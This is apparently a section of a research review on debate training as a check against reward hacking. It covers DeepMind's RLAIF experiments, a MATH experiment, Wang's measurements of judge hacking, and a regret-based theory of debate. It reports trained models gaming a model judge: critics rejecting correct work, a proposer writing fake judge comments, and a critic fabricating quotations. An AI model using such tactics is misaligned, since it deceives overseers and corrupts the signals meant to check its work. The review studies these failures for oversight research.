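But judge accuracy got worse. In the longer debates with the weaker judge, accuracy fell sharply after about 50 training steps, mainly because the judge rejected more and more correct solutions. The critic had learned to condemn every solution harshly, even correct ones. It had also learned to call the solution correct in its first statement and attack it in its last, when the proposer could no longer reply. The stronger judge also began to reject correct solutions, but more slowly.

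This is judge hacking, and the game encouraged it by rewarding the critic for getting solutions rejected. The critic earned nothing for honestly saying that a solution was correct. The proposer improved anyway, presumably because correct solutions still won somewhat more often than wrong ones.

The positive result is tentative because the team ran each set-up with a single random seed and put more work into the prompts for debate than into those for the version without a critic. The team also did not test an untrained critic, so it is unclear whether training the critic helped.

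### Debate training at Google DeepMind

*Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, published in August 2026, reports the most detailed training experiment so far. It shares several authors with DeepMind's 2024 study of weak judges. In RLAIF, or reinforcement learning from AI feedback, a model judge supplies the reward.

The team trained one model, of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class, to play both Alice, who solved a mathematics problem, and Bob, who read her solution and wrote a critique. It could reason privately before writing in either role. The judge was Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, a smaller model whose weights stayed fixed. The judge solved 66.7 percent of the test problems on its own. The model in training started slightly below that level and quickly passed it.

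The judge voted eight times on whether Alice's final answer was right. Alice's reward was the share of votes in her favour, and Bob's was the remaining share, so six votes for Alice earned her 0.75 and Bob 0.25. Bob also lost points for exceeding a limit of 50, 100 or 150 words, depending on the run.

The problems resembled those of the American Invitational Mathematics Examination, a contest for strong secondary-school students. The team used the known answers only to measure results, except in a comparison run that rewarded Alice for correct answers. Another comparison run had no critic, only Alice and the judge.

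Like macro-F1, the team's measure of the judge gives a low score to one who accepts nearly everything. It is the Matthews correlation coefficient:

MCC = (TP × TN − FP × FN) / √((TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN))

TP and FP are the numbers of right and wrong answers the judge accepts, and TN and FN are the numbers of wrong and right answers it rejects. A perfect judge has an MCC of 1, and random guessing averages 0. Suppose 750 of 1,000 answers are right, and the judge accepts 700 of them along with 100 wrong ones. Its accuracy is 85 percent and its MCC is 0.58. If training then leads it to accept 740 right answers and 225 wrong ones, accuracy falls only to 76.5 percent, but MCC falls to 0.20.

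### Training with and without a critic

Without Bob, Alice's reward kept rising while the judge's MCC steadily fell. Her accuracy rose at first, then declined. She had learned to write comments into her solutions in the voice of the judge or the absent Bob. About 90 percent of her solutions contained such comments by 30 percent of the way through training, and almost all did by 60 percent. The judge's explanations shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial.

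In one problem, a secretary always types the top letter on a pile. The boss adds nine letters to the pile during the day, in order, and the secretary has typed letter 8 by lunchtime. How many typing orders are possible after lunch? Alice reasoned that any subset of the first seven letters might remain, which gives 2⁷ = 128 possibilities, and assumed that letter 9 would be typed first after lunch. But the secretary may have typed letter 9 already, or it may arrive at any point in the afternoon. If k of the first seven letters remain, there are k + 2 possibilities for letter 9, and summing over the subsets gives 704. Alice's solution included "Bob can't find flaws" and "Easy win". The judge repeated her reasoning and accepted it.

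With Bob in the game, the judge's MCC stayed stable for much longer, and Alice's accuracy stayed near its peak instead of declining. She no longer impersonated the judge, though she still skipped steps and sometimes declared a problem flawed. In one debate, she minimized an expression using a value that could never occur. Bob explained the error in under 100 words, and the judge correctly ruled against her.

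The team also compared the highest accuracy that each method reached on new problems:

| Training | Peak proposer accuracy | Lower end of the 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Judge alone | 72.63% | 71.74% |
| Debate | 74.74% | 73.69% |
| True answers | 77.30% | 75.85% |

Training on true answers beat training on the judge alone by 4.67 points, and debate recovered 2.11 of them:

(74.74 − 72.63) / (77.30 − 72.63) = 2.11 / 4.67 ≈ 45%

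This percentage is less certain than it looks because it is one small difference divided by another. If debate's actual peak were at the lower end of its interval and the other two figures stayed the same, the share would be 23 percent. If only the peak for true answers were at the lower end of its interval, the share would be 66 percent.

Comparing peaks also favours the method without a critic, because a developer who lacks the true answers can't find the peak and would probably train past it. The researchers consider debate's stability more important than the 2-point gain, and this seems right.

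### How firm the result is

The researchers pooled four debate runs, three runs without a critic, and one run on true answers. They report that the debate runs behaved similarly, although three had different word limits and the fourth had different instructions for Bob. They estimate a 99.87 percent probability that debate had the higher peak, but acknowledge that this is too confident because they treated repeated attempts at one problem as independent.

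Training was slower under debate, which complicates the comparison. The researchers cut the learning rate to a quarter to keep training stable, and only half of each batch taught Alice to solve problems. Slower training would delay judge hacking too, and the researchers do not report a run without a critic at the same pace. But speed is probably not the whole explanation. Alice's accuracy under debate levelled off about 40 percent of the way through training and did not collapse afterwards, so she had plenty of time to start hacking the judge after she stopped improving at mathematics.

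The levelling-off also bears on the play assumption. The team set versions of Alice and Bob from slightly different stages of training against each other. Alice kept improving for about the first 40 percent of training and Bob for about the first 25 percent. Neither improved consistently after that, and the researchers saw no clear sign of the cycling between strategies that the 2018 paper had warned about. This doesn't show that the players had found their best strategies, because both may have stopped discovering new ones, and the test matched them only against opponents from similar stages of training.

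Training did not make Bob honest. One version of his instructions told him to confirm correct solutions and criticize only serious flaws. Early in training he often conceded, but by the end he rarely did, because conceding earned him almost no reward. He pointed out genuine gaps in Alice's reasoning but also quibbled over the wording of problems, such as whether a number had to be real. He behaved the same way whichever instructions he received.

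Training Bob still seems to have mattered. In preliminary runs, critics that did not learn were no better than no critic, whereas Arcadia had found that an ordinary critic was enough. The difference between training and selection could explain the conflicting results. Over many training steps, Alice can learn to beat a fixed critic just as she learns to beat a fixed judge, while selection picks the best answer to each question separately.

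Another DeepMind result supports this explanation. When the team trained the model on only a fifth of the problems, its mathematical skill generalized less well to new problems, but its ability to convince the judge generalized better. The researchers suggest that the judge makes similar errors on all questions, while each mathematical skill applies only to some. Tricks that fool the judge may therefore generalize more easily than mathematical skills.

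The team also tried two simpler defences that did not use a critic. Asking the judge to choose the better of two solutions led to faster hacking. Making Alice present her work in short numbered steps lowered her peak accuracy and made the later decline steeper.

### A weaker judge and an extra reply

The theory predicts that debate helps most when the judge can do little alone. To test this, the DeepMind team stopped the judge from reasoning privately and limited its response to fewer than 50 words. They compared training without a critic, training with one critique, and training with a three-part game in which Alice also replied to Bob.

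The judge deteriorated fastest without a critic and most slowly when Alice could reply, and Alice was more accurate the more slowly the judge deteriorated. With the reply, training against the weakened judge made Alice almost as accurate as training against the normal judge with one critique. The reply did not help with the normal judge, whose performance was already stable.

This is some of the best evidence from training that an extra turn can make up for a weaker judge. But the debaters did not use the turn as the theory describes. When the judge was weakened, Bob often invented quotations or falsely claimed that Alice had misread the question, and Alice answered with accusations, bold type and capital letters. The researchers call the improvement in judging and in Alice's solutions a tentative positive sign, but say they had hoped both players would behave better.

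### Telling the debaters to mislead

In another test, the researchers instructed Alice to hide a mistake in her solution and give a wrong final answer. At first her accuracy was very low, and she sometimes gave the plan away by writing "Wait, I was supposed to give a wrong answer". Training then taught her to ignore the instruction, and her peak accuracy was close to that of an Alice with normal instructions. With the weakened judge, this happened even when the researchers also told Bob to mislead the judge, although Bob kept inventing errors and the judge was less reliable than in normal debates.

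The researchers think it was easier to win by solving a problem correctly than by defending a wrong answer. Much of this effect comes from reinforcement learning in general, because the rewards also overrode the instruction when there was no critic. Debate itself raised the peak and made the judge more robust.

An instruction in a prompt is also easy to unlearn. A model that had acquired a deceptive goal in training might hide it whenever that was to its advantage, in which case these rewards would not remove it. The researchers call their test relatively mild and leave learned deception to future work.

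### Knowing the answer and conveying it

The team also tested whether Bob could be a better critic than the game had made him. They froze Alice and trained Bob using the true answers, with two different rewards. Bob learned to classify Alice's solutions reasonably well when rewarded for classifying them correctly, but improved only slowly when rewarded for convincing the frozen judge of the correct verdict.

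Bob could therefore learn to recognize mistakes more easily than to convey them. The researchers suspect that the judge was too inconsistent to give a useful signal or changed its verdict too rarely. With an obfuscated argument, by contrast, the critic can't find the flaw. Bob's difficulty also weakens the case for the honest-advantage assumption, since an honest critic gains little from knowing the truth if the judge doesn't respond to it.

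The experiment's rules made the task harder by requiring the judge to decide whether Alice's final answer was right, since a solution with faulty reasoning can still end with the right answer. Even after Bob exposed a flaw, the judge might have to solve the problem without help. A debate about whether each step was valid would come closer to the theory.

### Why the two mathematics experiments disagree

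Proposer accuracy rose in both experiments, but the judge got worse in the MATH experiment and stayed fairly stable at DeepMind. The set-ups differed in several ways:

| | MATH experiment | DeepMind |
|---|---|---|
| Debaters | Qwen3-30B | Gemini 2.5 Flash class |
| Judge | Llama 3.1 8B or Qwen3-30B | Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite |
| Problems | Harder part of MATH | Similar to a national contest |
| Limit on each critique | 768 tokens | 50 to 150 words |
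| Debate runs | One per set-up | Four, pooled |

*Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* attributes the difference mainly to difficulty. Qwen3-30B could already solve most of the MATH problems, and the DeepMind team think this is why the other experimenters had to handicap it with short responses. Gemini still had to learn both to solve the DeepMind problems and to criticize solutions. Difficulty could matter because a critic that sees mostly correct solutions can win mainly by attacking correct work. But nobody has trained the same models on both sets of problems, so this explanation is untested. Difficulty alone also did not keep Bob honest, since he fabricated quotations on the hard problems when the judge was weak.

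The word limit has better support because DeepMind's preliminary runs, which had no limit, failed in much the same way as the MATH experiment. Bob's critiques grew longer, the judge favoured long critiques, and Bob won on almost every problem. The researchers conclude that judge hacking is probably the default result of debate training unless developers restrict the players. The MATH experiment did have a limit, but it was 768 tokens, several times the length of DeepMind's longest critiques. Even at 150 words, Bob was more aggressive and sometimes dominated the game.

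The judge's strength also mattered. The MATH critic took longer to exploit the stronger judge, and DeepMind's judge became less robust when weakened. Giving the critic the last word probably mattered less, since Bob also spoke last in DeepMind's main experiment. It may still be dangerous with a weak judge, because DeepMind's weakened judge was more stable when Alice could reply.

On this evidence, tight word limits and a capable judge contributed more to DeepMind's success than harder problems did. But a short limit can keep Bob from explaining a subtle error, and debate is supposed to work when the judge is much weaker than the debaters. Developers also have to adjust word limits by trial and error. DeepMind could tell when the game was out of balance because it had the true answers.

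### Judge quality and the ability gap

When DeepMind weakened the judge, it both lowered the judge's quality and widened the gap between judge and debaters. Either change could have sped up the hacking. Wang (2026), in *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, tried to separate the two effects by pairing models of different sizes. Instead of debating, a small model solved grade-school mathematics problems, and a frozen judge that could not see the correct answer rewarded solutions that looked right.

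Wang used 12 pairs of models. For each judge, Wang measured how often it initially scored a random right answer above a random wrong one, a figure known as the AUC. To measure the depth of hacking, let F₀ be the share of wrong answers that the judge accepted before training and F the share it accepted later. The fooled fraction is

h = (F − F₀) / (1 − F₀)

If a judge at first accepts 26.5 percent of wrong answers and later accepts 86 percent, h is about 0.81. These are eight of the pairs:

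| Trained model | Judge | Judge's size relative to the trained model | Initial AUC | Steps until h reached 0.5 | Final h |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 0.5B | Qwen 1.5B | 3.1 | 0.740 | 19 | 0.98 |
| Qwen 0.5B | Qwen 3B | 6.3 | 0.844 | 26 | 0.82 |
| Qwen 0.5B | Qwen 7B | 15.5 | 0.885 | 192 (estimate) | 0.37 |
| Qwen 0.5B | Llama 8B | 16.4 | 0.842 | 44 | 0.67 |
| Qwen 0.5B | OLMo 7B | 14.9 | 0.829 | 25 | 0.85 |
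| Qwen 1.5B | Qwen 1.5B | 1.0 | 0.677 | 21 | 0.97 |
| Qwen 1.5B | Qwen 3B | 2.0 | 0.808 | 37 | 0.65 |
| Qwen 1.5B | Qwen 7B | 4.9 | 0.873 | 90 | 0.41 |

In a comparison Wang had chosen in advance, the 3B judge was fooled 3.5 times sooner by the 0.5B model than the 7B judge was by the 1.5B model. If the size gap determined how long a judge lasted, the 3B judge should have lasted longer, because it was 6.3 times the size of the model trained against it and the 7B judge was only 4.9 times. Across all 12 pairs, judges with a higher initial AUC were fooled less by the end (a correlation of −0.69). Within each model family, larger judges were also fooled less.

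Judge quality therefore looks like a better guide than the gap to how deep the hacking goes, but it is unclear which factor better predicts its pace. With 12 pairs, Wang could not formally separate the effects of quality and gap on either measure. Judge size was also an unreliable guide across model families, since the final h for judges of 7 to 8 billion parameters ranged from 0.37 to 0.85.

The study provides little evidence about the case that matters most for oversight, in which the judge is weaker than the model it judges. Only one judge was smaller than the model it judged, but it solved the problems about as well as that model and came from a different family. Wang calls this an unclean test of a weaker judge.

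Training against the judge also taught the models little mathematics. The accuracy of the model's most likely answers on new problems did not rise by more than 4 points on average in any pair. When Wang rewarded correct answers instead, the 1.5B model gained 5.4 points, while the 0.5B model made no clear gain. Most of the accepted errors that Wang examined were ordinary mistakes in fluent solutions, not strange strings of text. In one that the 7B judge accepted, the model added 5, 8 and 28 and got 31. An opponent could easily have pointed out that mistake, but Wang did not test whether a critic would have slowed the hacking.

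### When a debater's objective allows mistakes

In November 2026, Lechner and colleagues examined what debaters should aim for while they are still learning what the judge accepts. In their model, the debaters see each verdict but never the true answer. The usual objective is for each debater to prepare for the worst case and lose as few debates as possible. Lechner and colleagues prove that this objective can allow mistakes to continue forever, even with a faultless judge.

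Their example has one question, which the debaters face again and again. The answer is either 0 or 1. The proposer chooses an answer and one of two arguments, without knowing which argument is strong. The critic then replies 0 or 1:

| Proposer's argument | Verdict if the critic replies 0 | Verdict if the critic replies 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Strong | The true answer | The true answer |
| Weak | 0 | 1 |

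Suppose the true answer is 1, and the proposer starts with the answer 0 and the weak argument, which happens one time in four. If the critic replies 0, the judge rules for 0. The proposer has won, so it has no reason to change and repeats the mistake in every round. On average, at least a quarter of answers are wrong.

This critic counts as optimal under a worst-case standard, even though it agrees with its opponent and loses every time. In the worst case, the proposer has the right answer and the strong argument from the start, so every critic loses every round and all critics rank equally.

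Lechner and colleagues therefore propose that debaters minimize regret. A critic's regret counts only the debates it could have won, leaving out those in which the proposer had the right answer and an argument that no reply could defeat. Let T be the number of debates, U the number of these unwinnable ones, and L_P and L_R the losses of the proposer and the critic. Someone loses every debate, so T = L_P + L_R. The proposer is never mistaken in the unwinnable debates, which gives

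mistakes ≤ T − U = L_P + (L_R − U)

The right-hand side is the proposer's regret plus the critic's. If both are small, the proposer makes few mistakes. In the example, a critic that minimizes regret always contradicts the proposer. The proposer then loses unless it combines the right answer with the strong argument, and it makes at most 1.5 mistakes on average before finding that combination.

The theorem does not imply that the trained critics above would become useless in this way. They learned from average rewards against real opponents, so a critic that contradicted a wrong answer earned more than one that agreed. They had the opposite fault and attacked right answers as well. Using regret would not fix that, because the bound assumes a judge who never errs. A critic that can persuade the judge to reject a correct, well-argued solution can win a debate that is unwinnable under the theory.
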